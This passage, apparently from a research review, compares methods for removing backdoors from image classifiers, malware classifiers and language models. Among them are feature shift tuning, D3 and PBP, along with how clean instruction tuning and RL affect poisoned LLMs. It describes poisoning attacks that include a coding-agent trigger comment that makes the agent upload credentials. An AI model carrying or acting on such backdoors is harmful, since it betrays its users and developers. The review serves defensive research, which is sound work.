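A more plausible cause is that Min and colleagues trained most of their backdoored models at a higher learning rate, which seems to have produced stronger backdoors. At a 1% poisoning rate, BadNets started at an ASR of 100% for Min and colleagues and 74% for Zhu and colleagues, and Blended started at 98% and 74%. The two groups' results agree closely for WaNet, the one attack for which both used a learning rate of 0.01. This is weak evidence, because WaNet backdoors are easy to remove anyway and the results for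 SSBA also agree. The stronger Blended trigger in the retest may explain some of the difference for that attack.

Running both implementations on the same poisoned models would settle the matter, but nobody has done so yet. The original results for low poisoning rates also appear to contain a copying error. The plain fine-tuning figures for 1% are identical to those for 5%, so it isn't clear how much FT-SAM improved on plain fine-tuning at 1%.

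On Tiny ImageNet, Min and colleagues measured a mean ASR of 58.5%, compared with 1.2% in the original tests, but the two experiments have little in common beyond the images. Min and colleagues used a Swin Transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches and had already been trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, with ρ = 6. The learning rate times the number of updates was about 3 in these runs and 20 in the original ones, so the transformer received much less training by this measure.

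The outcome also varied by attack. ASR stayed between 60% and 98% for BadNets and between 76% and 92% for Blended, but fell to between 0.02% and 22% for SSBA. Accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 81.3%, so a much higher learning rate might have done more harm than good. Feature shift tuning reduced mean ASR to 0.2% on the same transformers, with accuracy at 79.7%.

Other, less specific evidence on transformers supports the same conclusion. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that defences that work well on convolutional networks are significantly less effective on vision transformers. A good FT-SAM result on a ResNet is therefore not a good reason to expect the method to work on a transformer.

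Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, retested FT-SAM with different kinds of clean data. One of them also worked on the original method, so the retest is not fully independent. The poisoning rate was 10% for all the backdoored models. With CIFAR-10 images held back from the original training set, FT-SAM reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.2%, with accuracy at 90.2%. With similar photographs from ImageNet, the ASR was 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 79.7%. Blended still succeeded 10.1% of the time with the ImageNet photographs.

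The worst case was Tiny ImageNet with images from a generative model as the clean data. FT-SAM cut ASR to 2% or less for BadNets, Blended and Input-aware, but clean accuracy fell to between 15% and 22%, compared with the usual 56% or so for such networks on this dataset. SAM moves the weights further than plain fine-tuning, so the clean data has to be good enough to preserve accuracy on the ordinary task.

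### Natural gradient fine-tuning

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* that a model that learns both clean and poisoned data ends up in a sharper minimum than a clean model, and that moving it to a flatter one removes the backdoor. Using clean CIFAR-10 images, they measured λ_max, a measure of curvature, at about 20 for a clean PreAct-ResNet18 and between 564 and 716 for models with four different backdoors.

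Sharpness and ASR also fell together. When the researchers fine-tuned all layers, λ_max dropped below 5 and ASR fell to about 5%. When they trained only the classifier head with ordinary gradient descent, λ_max stayed above 440 and ASR above 93%.

These measurements don't show that sharpness keeps the backdoor working. Successful purification changes many properties of a model at once, and the purified models were flatter than even the clean one, so they had not returned to a normal state. Sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights, which can often change without affecting any prediction. Pham and colleagues have also shown that an attacker can place a backdoor in a flat region.

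The same group offers a theoretical argument in Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most L_c on clean examples and L_b on poisoned ones, with L_b the larger. The theorem then gives L_b as an upper bound on the curvature of the backdoored model's overall loss. But a higher upper bound doesn't mean the curvature at the minimum is higher, so the case still depends on the measurements.

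Their 2023 method, natural gradient fine-tuning (NGF), trains only the classifier head. It relies on the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in each weight and each pair of weights. For n clean images it is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla \log p(y_j \mid x_j)\, \nabla \log p(y_j \mid x_j)^{\top}$$

where the gradients are taken with respect to the head's weights φ. An NGF update multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of this matrix:

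$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta \, F^{-1} \nabla L_p(\phi)$$

The update takes short steps in directions where predictions change sharply and long steps in directions where they barely change. It can therefore move the weights far even when the gradient on clean data is small.

For a CIFAR-10 head with 5,120 weights, F has about 26 million entries, which a computer can handle. For all the network's weights, it would have more than a hundred trillion. With only 500 clean images, F also has no exact inverse, because 500 examples cannot determine 5,120 independent directions. Any implementation therefore needs an approximation or a small added constant.

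The loss L_p includes a penalty for moving weights that matter to the clean task:

$$L_p(\phi) = L(\phi) + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\phi_i - \bar\phi_i)^2$$

Here φ̄ is the backdoored model's head, and F_ii, computed at φ̄ on clean images, measures the importance of weight i. The penalty keeps important weights near their original values and lets the others move freely. Across seven attacks, it raised mean accuracy by 0.7 points and hardly affected ASR.

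Karim and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate and 1% clean data. The figures below are averages over the seven attacks.

| Training | Layers trained | Mean ASR | Mean clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.0% | 91.5% | – |
| Ordinary gradient descent | all | 7.0% | 85.3% | 78 s |
| SAM | all | 5.9% | 85.7% | 116 s |
| Ordinary gradient descent, 2,500 epochs | head only | 47.3% | 88.8% | 908 s |
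| NGF | head only | 4.5% | 87.6% | 38 s |
| NGF | all | 3.7% | 88.0% | 173 s |

NGF on the head alone was the fastest option and kept more accuracy than SAM or plain fine-tuning of the whole network. Most of the remaining ASR came from the composite backdoor, which still succeeded 24.6% of the time. On the full ImageNet, which few others test, NGF left ASRs between 3% and 5% after two epochs with 3% clean data. Accuracy fell by about four points.

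The plain fine-tuning baseline in this table contradicts the one in the FT-SAM experiments. With the same nominal learning rate, number of epochs and share of clean data, it reduced Blended's attack success rate to 4.8% here but only to 88.0% for Zhu and colleagues. The runs in this table probably changed the weights far more, which would explain the difference and leave SAM little to add. Their Blended models lost more than six points of accuracy, compared with little more than one in the FT-SAM experiments. The 2024 work criticises FT-SAM for poor clean accuracy, but in this comparison SAM was slightly more accurate than plain fine-tuning.

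Training only the head can also work without a natural gradient. When Karim and colleagues ran SAM on the head alone, the attack success rate stayed near 90%. But Min and colleagues' linear probing, which also trains only the head, worked at a 10% poisoning rate with learning rates at least thirty times the 0.01 that Karim and colleagues generally used. Natural gradient fine-tuning (NGF) may therefore work largely because it takes longer steps.

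Min and colleagues also retested NGF with its official code, and mean ASR on CIFAR-10 was 15.0%. Unlike SAM, NGF did only slightly worse as the poisoning rate fell, with mean ASR rising from 13.0% at a rate of 5% to 15.4% at 0.5%. This is puzzling if low poisoning rates entangle features so that no new head can separate them. At 0.5%, NGF cut the ASR of BadNets to 10.2%, whereas linear probing had no effect. If the code trained only the head, as the method prescribes, the features cannot have been completely entangled. On the Swin Transformer, NGF left a mean ASR of 45.4%, somewhat lower than SAM's, and its accuracy was 78.6%.

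## Forcing features and weights away from the poisoned model

Plain fine-tuning, higher learning rates and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) all train on the clean loss and differ mainly in how they move the weights. If the nearest weights with a low clean loss still contain the backdoor, a defender can change the objective instead and reward distance from the starting model:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) - \mu \, d(\theta, \theta_{\text{init}})$$

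Here L is the clean loss, d measures how far the weights have moved from those of the received model, and μ sets how much that distance counts. Maximizing distance alone doesn't ensure a usable model, because a network with random weights is also far from the backdoored one. Methods of this kind differ mainly in which weights they push away and how they protect accuracy.

### Replacing the classifier head

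Min and colleagues wanted to force the feature extractor to change, because at low poisoning rates the features of triggered images mix with those of the target class. They first froze the original head and trained only the extractor. The features changed too little, probably because the old head still classified the old features well.

They then gave the model a new head with random weights and tried two ways of training it. They tested both on eight CIFAR-10 models with poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, where plain fine-tuning left a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 74.4%. Training the whole network reduced mean ASR to 52.6%, with clean accuracy at 93.6%, about one point below the original models. Keeping the random head fixed and training only the extractor reduced mean ASR to 15.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 91.8%, almost three points below the original models.

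The first variant probably fails because the old features are still there when training starts. Training can quickly lower the clean loss by rebuilding something close to the old head on top of them, and the trigger then works again. With this variant, BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate still succeeded 79.3% of the time. A fixed random head forces the extractor to move each class to a new place. The drawback is that the extractor has to fit the head's arbitrary directions, however awkward they are. Even this variant left the label-consistent attack with an ASR of 65.0% at a 1% poisoning rate.

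On GTSRB traffic signs, the ASR of both variants rose again as training continued. Clean training was gradually restoring the backdoor, even though no training image contained the trigger.

### Feature shift tuning

Feature shift tuning (FST), the method that Min and colleagues developed from these experiments, trains the whole network but penalises any return to the old head. Let θ now stand for the weights of the feature extractor alone, w for those of the new head and w_ori for those of the backdoored head. The objective is

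$$\min_{\theta, w} \; L(\theta, w) + \alpha \, \langle w, w_{\text{ori}} \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert_2 = \lVert w_{\text{ori}} \rVert_2$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which falls as the new head turns away from the old one. The constraint fixes the length of w, so the penalty depends only on the angle between the heads. Without the constraint, training could lower the penalty without limit by lengthening w in the direction opposite to the old head.

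The algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace the head with random weights and keep the feature extractor as received.
2. Draw a batch of clean images and compute the gradients of the clean loss.
3. Update the extractor in the ordinary way, θ ← θ − η∇_θ L.
4. Update the head with the extra term, w ← w − η(∇_w L + αw_ori).
5. Rescale w to the length of w_ori, and return to step 2.

For CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set α to 0.2 and trained for ten epochs with a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 128. With 1,000 clean images, that is about 80 updates. A randomly initialized head with 5,120 weights starts almost exactly at right angles to the old head. If the penalty acted alone, 80 updates would turn the new head to roughly 150 degrees from the old one, so the penalty is strong at α = 0.2. The clean loss works against it while the extractor still produces the old features.

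### Why head weights can stand in for hidden features

Without knowing the trigger, a defender cannot take the most direct approach, which is to separate the features of triggered images from those of clean ones. Min and colleagues instead treat the old head as a proxy for the features the backdoored model learned.

A simplified calculation shows why this can work. The head's score for class k is the inner product of its weight vector w_k with the image's feature vector. For the backdoor to work, the trigger has to raise the score of the target class t, and the most efficient way is to shift the features along the old weight vector for that class. Suppose the shift is c times w_t,ori. Under the new head, the trigger then changes the target's score by

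$$c \, \langle w_t, w_{t,\text{ori}} \rangle$$

The FST penalty sums these inner products over all classes, so it covers the target class even though the defender doesn't know which class that is. If the target class's inner product becomes negative, the old trigger features lower that class's score.

The clean loss penalizes misclassifying real birds, so fine-tuning changes the extractor to make their features match the new head. No training image contains the trigger, so the objective does not move the trigger's features along with them. The calculation is only approximate, because the trigger may shift features in other directions and the extractor changes during training. But it is consistent with two-dimensional plots of a Blended model with a 1% poisoning rate, in which the triggered images were mixed with the target class before FST and clearly separated from it afterwards.

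### How well feature shift tuning works

Min and colleagues tested FST mainly at poisoning rates of 5% and below, where plain fine-tuning had failed. The table gives mean ASR and clean accuracy over 19 models for CIFAR-10, 16 for GTSRB and 9 for Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models were ResNet-18s, and the Tiny ImageNet models were pretrained Swin Transformers.

| Training | CIFAR-10: ASR / accuracy | GTSRB: ASR / accuracy | Tiny ImageNet: ASR / accuracy |
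|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% / 94.1% | 82.1% / 97.4% | 95.4% / 85.2% |
| New head, whole network trained | 43.9% / 93.4% | 67.0% / 97.3% | 1.9% / 80.4% |
| New head kept fixed, extractor trained | 11.8% / 91.5% | 43.9% / 95.2% | 0.01% / 71.5% |
| FST | 0.5% / 93.1% | 0.4% / 96.2% | 0.2% / 79.7% |

FST lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 point on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on GTSRB and 5.5 on Tiny ImageNet. Some losses were larger, such as 4.8 points for a GTSRB model with BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate. The closest competitor on CIFAR-10 was adversarial neuron pruning, which deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. Its mean ASR was 7.9%, although the researchers chose its pruning threshold using the ASR results, which a real defender could not do. At poisoning rates from 10% to 30%, no attack had an ASR above 3.4% after FST on either CIFAR-10 or GTSRB.

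On CIFAR-10, the new head accounts for about half of the drop in mean ASR and the penalty accounts for the other half. On GTSRB, the penalty accounts for about four fifths. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 lowered the ASR of BadNets and Blended to below 5%. Larger values of α kept it below 4% and reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

On the transformers, by contrast, the new head seems to account for nearly all of the backdoor removal. Min and colleagues set both α and the learning rate to 0.001 there, so the penalty alone would turn the head by little more than one degree over the whole run. On CIFAR-100, with the same settings and the same kind of transformer, FST and a new head without the penalty gave almost identical results, with mean ASRs of 0.34% and 0.38% and accuracy near 80% for both. These backdoors may also be shallower, since the attack had only ten epochs of training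 to add them to a network pretrained on ImageNet. However, removing them was not trivial, since SAM left most of the BadNets and Blended backdoors working.

The chosen α thus ranges from 0.2 down to 0.001, which gives a defender with a new type of model little guidance.

FST also did well against Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep triggered images from forming a separate cluster. The attacker poisons 150 CIFAR-10 images and adds the trigger to 150 more but keeps their correct labels, so the model learns a less conspicuous response. On CIFAR-10, FST reduced the ASR from 83.0% to 1.4% and accuracy fell by half a point. On GTSRB, the ASR fell from 92.4% to 0.7%. FST also reduced the ASR of a related attack, Adaptive-Patch, from 96.8% to 0.3%. In a third type of attack, the attacker controls training and penalises differences between clean and triggered features. FST cut its ASR below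 1% in all six tests. All these attacks are designed to evade defences that look for separate clusters, and none is designed to withstand a change of head.

Results were less uniform on other networks. Mean ASR on CIFAR-10 was 2.7% for both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, although the label-consistent attack kept an ASR of 17.2% on the former and 13.7% on the latter at the lowest poisoning rate. VGG19-BN ends in several linear layers instead of one, and applying FST to the last of them alone did not remove the backdoors. Min and colleagues then added up the penalty over all the linear layers:

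$$\alpha \sum_i \langle w_i, w_{i,\text{ori}} \rangle$$

This reduced mean ASR to 6.2%, but Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 45.4% of the time and accuracy fell by 4.4 points. A backdoor can evidently remain in layers that the penalty doesn't reach.

### Distance-driven detoxification

Wei and colleagues arrived at a similar method from a different observation. They had found that plain fine-tuning moves the weights in a useful direction but stops while both the clean and the backdoor loss are still low. Their method, distance-driven detoxification (D3), makes distance the main goal and treats accuracy as a condition:

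$$\max_\theta \; d(\theta, \theta_{\text{init}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \le \epsilon$$

The D3 paper identifies three obstacles to solving this directly. First, a model far from its starting point may fit the small clean dataset but do badly on other images. D3 therefore measures distance only over selected weights, θ_s. In the main experiments, these are the weights of the linear layers, which in a PreAct-ResNet18 means the classifier head.

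Second, doubling every weight in a linear head produces a large distance without changing which class has the highest score. D3 prevents this by keeping the length of θ_s fixed. Third, checking the cap on the clean loss exactly would require a pass through the whole clean dataset at every step. D3 replaces the cap with a penalty that can be estimated from batches:

$$\min_\theta \; -\lVert \theta_s - \theta_{\text{init},s} \rVert + \lambda \max(0, \, L(\theta) - \epsilon)$$

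Wei and colleagues solve this with projected gradient descent. Each step follows the gradient of the objective and then rescales θ_s to its permitted length. The standard settings are λ = 10 and ε = 0.1. A clean loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct label.

The penalty is zero while the clean loss is below 0.1, so training only pushes the head away from its original weights. Once the clean loss exceeds 0.1, its gradient returns with a weight of ten, and the whole network, including the feature extractor, adapts to the new head. The clean loss therefore tends to stay near 0.1 instead of shrinking to almost zero, which avoids the tiny gradients that stall plain fine-tuning.

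D3 and FST are more alike than their descriptions suggest. If the new and old heads have the same length, then

$$\lVert w - w_{\text{ori}} \rVert^2 = 2\lVert w_{\text{ori}} \rVert^2 - 2\langle w, w_{\text{ori}} \rangle$$

so maximising the distance is the same as minimising the inner product. What differs is the balance between this term and the clean loss. FST always tries to lower the clean loss further, whereas D3 accepts any value below the cap and uses the slack to gain distance.

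On seven CIFAR-10 models with a 10% poisoning rate and 5% clean data, D3 cut mean ASR from 96.9% to 0.5%. The highest remaining ASR was 1.3%, for the LF attack. When Wei and colleagues ran FT-SAM on the same models, the mean ASR was 3.9%, and the ASR for Blended was 11.6%. They report similar success for D3 on GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet.

D3 raised mean clean accuracy from 91.0% to 91.9%, but the gain came from the SIG, WaNet and Input-aware models, which also improved under plain fine-tuning. On the other four models, D3 lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average, as much as plain fine-tuning did. FT-SAM lowered it by about half a point.

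D3 also worked across a wide range of poisoning rates. For BadNets, Blended and LF, ASR was at most 1.3% at a poisoning rate of 1% and at most 2.1% at 50%. Wei and colleagues did not test rates below 1% in that comparison, whereas FST has been tested at these lower, harder rates. The distance term adds little computation. In an earlier version of the work, D3 ran faster than most other defences for the same number of epochs.

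The two settings affect the balance between ASR and accuracy to different degrees. Raising the cap ε from 0 to 0.5 lowered mean ASR over three attacks from 0.8% to 0.2% and accuracy by 0.4 points, so its exact value hardly matters. The multiplier λ matters more:

| λ | Mean ASR | ASR for Blended | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 92.1% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 92.4% |
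| 30 | 2.3% | 4.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 | 9.4% | 23.4% | 92.5% |

The gradient of the distance term always has length one, so the term pushes the head equally hard however far it has moved. When the clean loss exceeds the cap, a clean gradient of length 0.1 balances that push if λ is 10, and one of length 0.025 balances it if λ is 40, so a higher λ stops the head earlier.

### Backdoors planted in flat regions

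An attacker who expects the defender to fine-tune can train the backdoored model with SAM, which places it in a wide, flat region of the loss that is harder to leave. Wei and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with SAM budgets from 1 to 3, where a larger budget gives a flatter region. The table lists ASR after each defence at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Defence | BadNets, budget 1 → 3 | Blended, budget 1 → 3 |
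|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% → 95.6% | 99.7% → 99.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 26.3% → 71.2% | 71.8% → 82.2% |
| FT-SAM | 17.7% → 54.8% | 72.7% → 91.9% |
| Super-fine-tuning | 46.4% → 73.2% | 88.7% → 95.2% |
| FST | 1.4% → 4.0% | 3.6% → 12.6% |
| D3 | 0.8% → 1.2% | 0.1% → 2.7% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 90% and 93% for every defence in the table. The methods that rely on larger or better-placed steps mostly fail here, while the two that explicitly push the head away from the poisoned model still work. This is good evidence for rewarding distance, because a flat loss removes the gradient that would otherwise move the weights out of the region but does not affect a distance term in the objective.

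The evidence that D3 is better than FST is weaker. D3's developers ran the comparison, on two attacks, and the best α for FST might be different for models trained in this way. Attackers could also use countermeasures other than flatness. They could imitate D3 during training, for example by repeatedly changing the head and rewarding a backdoor that survives the change. The D3 experiments did not include such an attack.

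### Noise and reversed gradients in malware classifiers

Pushing the head away works less well in the networks studied in *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), which have three fully connected hidden layers and no convolutional ones. These networks classify software as benign or malicious. The input is a list of features extracted from a program, such as the permissions an Android app requests. The trigger is a particular combination of feature values, and the target label is always "benign", so that malware with the trigger evades detection.

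The researchers found that models often returned to the backdoored function even when fine-tuned on clean data, much as the re-initialised GTSRB models had. They suggest this happens because some benign programs share features with the trigger. Their two-phase method, PBP (post-training backdoor purification), is meant to prevent it.

In its first phase, PBP looks for the weights that matter most to the backdoor. It trains a new network from scratch on the clean data, using the ordinary loss plus a term that makes the mean and variance of each layer's activations match those stored in the backdoored model. The attacker's training data shaped these statistics, so a network that reproduces them should partly reconstruct the backdoor. PBP marks the weights with the largest gradients during this training and then discards the new network.

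The second phase returns to the backdoored model and adds random Gaussian noise to all its weights:

$$\theta_0 \leftarrow \theta_0 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise gives fine-tuning a damaged starting point, from which it has to make large updates to recover accuracy. PBP then alternates ordinary updates with updates that reverse the sign of the gradient for the marked weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, m \odot \nabla L(\theta), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if weight } i \text{ is marked} \\ \phantom{-}1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

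The operator ⊙ multiplies each gradient entry by the corresponding entry of m, so the marked weights move to raise the clean loss while the rest move to lower it. PBP alternates because reversing the gradients at every update would damage the ordinary task too much.

One set of tests used Android apps from the AndroZoo collection and the Jigsaw Puzzle attack, which protects a single malware family. The clean data was 10% of the training set. The table gives the ASR after each method.

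| Poisoning rate | Plain fine-tuning | New head, whole network trained | New head kept fixed | FST | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 70.4% | 81.1% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 98.8% | 13.3% |
| 2% | 100% | 56.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 100% | 99.9% | 56.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

FST either removed the backdoor or left it almost untouched, and only PBP worked at every rate. FST may have sometimes failed because Nguyen and colleagues treated only the final layer as the head, although these networks consist entirely of linear layers with simple nonlinear functions between them. On VGG19-BN, FST had failed in the same way until Min and colleagues extended the penalty to every linear layer. The malware experiments don't show whether that change would have helped.

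The second set of tests used Windows programs from the EMBER dataset. FST and both re-initialisation variants left an ASR above 99%, compared with 15–18% for PBP. The high ASR is weak evidence that the older methods failed, because the trigger consists of features typical of benign software. A classifier trained without any poison labelled 70% of the triggered malware as benign in one measurement and almost 90% in another, so perfect removal of the backdoor would still leave a high ASR. PBP goes beyond undoing the attack and makes the classifier more likely than a clean one to detect the triggered malware.

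The defense also raises the rate of false alarms. Accuracy on AndroZoo fell from about 98.6% to 96.8%, which more than doubled the number of errors. With only 1% of the training set as clean data, accuracy fell to between 91% and 96%. About 90% of the apps are benign, so a classifier that labeled every app benign would be almost as accurate as the worst of these results. More noise lowers both ASR and accuracy, and the researchers recommend a σ between 0.5 and 1.

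After PBP, twenty more epochs of ordinary training on clean data recovered 0.7 to 1.4 points of accuracy on AndroZoo. ASR rose in one case, from 3.8% to 5.7%, and fell in the other three, so the extra training did not restore the backdoor.

### Choosing by architecture and acceptable accuracy loss

For a convolutional network with a single linear head, such as a ResNet, FST and D3 are both good choices and usually lower accuracy by about one point. FST has worked better at very low poisoning rates, while D3 has worked better against backdoors planted in flat regions. Training with a new head but no penalty lowers accuracy slightly less, but it often leaves the backdoor working.

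If the network ends in several linear layers, the penalty has to cover all of them, and the user can expect to lose around four points. Some backdoors may survive even then.

On a pretrained transformer, replacing the head with a randomly initialized one and then training the whole network as usual is simpler than FST and about as effective in the available tests. It lowers accuracy by about five points. Keeping the random head fixed lowers accuracy by almost 14 points on Tiny ImageNet, with almost no added benefit. A user who cannot accept a five-point loss has no good alternative among these methods, since SAM kept only slightly more accuracy and left most of the backdoors in place. For fully connected classifiers on tabular data, PBP has the best results, if the user can tolerate more false alarms.

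With any of these methods, the user has to choose how hard to push without being able to measure ASR. The safest approach is to set an acceptable accuracy loss, then use the strongest setting that stays within it. In the D3 experiments, lowering λ from 40 to 10 reduced accuracy by 0.4 points and mean ASR from 9.4% to 0.3%. A validation set of 500 images is too small to detect a 0.4-point difference, so a user who raises λ because accuracy seems to improve may be responding to noise and bringing back part of the backdoor.

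## Clean instruction tuning and task training of language models

A developer who adopts a language model normally trains it further, first to follow instructions and then perhaps to do a particular job, such as fixing software bugs. This training doesn't target backdoors, but like plain fine-tuning of an image classifier, it uses data without the trigger. In published experiments, it has usually weakened backdoors that already worked, sometimes almost to nothing. It has been less reliable against backdoors from poisoned pretraining data, some of which started to work only after the clean training.

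### Training stages and points of entry

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example conversations or on records of completed tasks. For an example made up of tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in A} \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t})$$

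Here π_θ is the probability the model assigns to a token given all earlier tokens, and A is the set of tokens the model should generate. This is the same cross-entropy loss as in plain fine-tuning, with tokens in place of class labels.

Many developers then add preference training, often using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning (RL) often comes last. In RL, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt.

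A language model keeps the same output layer through instruction tuning and task training, so it can still produce the attacker's text or command after each stage. An image classifier, by contrast, loses the attacker's target label when its output layer is replaced with one for new classes.

A backdoor can enter at any stage of training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that SFT and preference data come from different and possibly untrusted sources, so separate attackers could poison each. Pretraining data is even more exposed, because anyone can publish on the web. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, estimate that an attacker could control up to 0.27% of one open pretraining corpus through Wikipedia alone.

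An attacker can also tamper with the model directly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists altered weights and adapters shared on public platforms among the points of entry. Some commercial products build on other companies' weights. Zhan and colleagues give the example of the coding tool Cursor, whose Composer 2 model started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

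### Continued pretraining on clean text

Mixing more clean data in with the poison gives little protection. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In all of them, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

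The same researchers tested the effect of training on clean data after poisoned data, using Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and added examples in which the text switches from English to German after a trigger phrase. ASR here means the share of triggered prompts after which the model changes language. Once ASR was close to 100%, they returned to training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

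The ASR fell slowly, and its speed depended on two things Souly and colleagues varied: the share of poisoned examples in a batch and how often a poisoned batch occurred. All three mixtures started with almost the same ASR, but one backdoor faded faster than another at first and was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A high ASR straight after poisoning is evidently a poor predictor of how long the backdoor will survive. Because they had only three cases, the researchers decline to say which kind of mixing makes a backdoor last.

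In a related run, five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining were followed by roughly 1,000 steps on clean text. The attack success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowers the rate only as much as going from 10 to 100.

The clean steps also made this backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it, but this soon became rare, so a developer would be less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

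### Instruction tuning of chatbots

In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data removed a backdoor almost completely. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them. The training data began with all the poisoned examples and an equal number of harmful requests that the model was to refuse, followed by harmless instruction data. After 100,000 of these harmless examples, ASR was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. At 32 examples per update, that is about 3,100 updates, although the published caption gives 32,000.

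Removing the backdoor may have made the model worse at other tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, its score on an easy science quiz fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering with single letters. They don't report this score for the 100,000-example run.

Training aimed at the attacker's target needs far less data. Fine-tuning on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate of a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, but a defender can only write such examples after guessing that the target is German text.

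The Llama backdoor came from a short fine-tuning run on a finished chat model. Zhang and colleagues had earlier studied backdoors from pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then turned each model into a chatbot with SFT and DPO, using public data for helpfulness and safety. Separate models carried three different backdoors, and the results differed sharply:

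- A backdoor that makes the model write gibberish survived both stages and worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. It still survived when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poison.
- A backdoor that makes the model repeat its hidden prompt also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more text than a handcrafted request extracted from unpoisoned models.
- A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. Triggered prompts produced no consistent increase in unsafe answers.

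Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety tuning overwrote the third backdoor. However, the trigger still changed the model's output drastically, often into incoherent text. The researchers suggest that the models, trained on only about 5% of the full corpus, may not have been capable enough to answer a harmful request coherently. Counting unsafe answers would miss a trigger that still works but produces nonsense, so the low figure is weak evidence that the backdoor was removed.

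These results do not show how much of a backdoor the chat training removed. For most of the attacks, the researchers had no ASR from before SFT to compare with, because a model that has only been pretrained does not yet hold conversations.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of coding agents

Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoors in finished models, so they could measure the backdoors' success rate before any clean training. The models were Qwen coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a short comment in code that the agent reads, and the target was a command that uploads a credentials file to the attacker. Before clean training, the trigger worked in all 100 test cases.

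The developer ran 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 records of successfully completed software tasks, then 150 RL updates on 1,600 other tasks. For most of the results below, the attacker, the developer and the evaluators all used different tasks. The last two rows come from an earlier setup in which there was some overlap.

| Model | Tasks | ASR before training | ASR after SFT | ASR after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
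| 3B | separate | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | separate | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | separate | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 3B | some overlap | 100% | 49% | 55% |
| 7B | some overlap | 100% | 40% | 44% |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the effect in every case. With 100 test cases, a one-point change is a single test case, so the RL results in the first three rows show no real change.

RL may sometimes strengthen what remains of a backdoor. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, ASR rose from 6% to 12% in the 30B model, and from 51% to 70% in the 7B model with overlapping tasks. The second increase is too large to result from the small number of test cases alone, but it comes from a single training run and is one of many comparisons. Zhan and colleagues have no explanation for it.

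The difference between the two arrangements is harder to interpret. With the same training settings, the same 3B model kept an ASR of 8% in one and 49% in the other. The poisoned data and the developer's SFT data shared only two complete conversations, though they may have shared more tasks. The researchers didn't isolate the cause, and ruling out chance would require repeated runs.

The 30B result also comes from a badly damaged model. It solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the researchers inserted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards, and it did not recover during SFT or RL. A developer would probably have rejected such a model. The smaller models solved none of the tasks even before the backdoor.

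The way RL works suggests why it left the backdoors in place. Zhan and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at each task, here four. Each attempt i gets a reward r_i, and the method computes how far that reward lies above or below the group's average:

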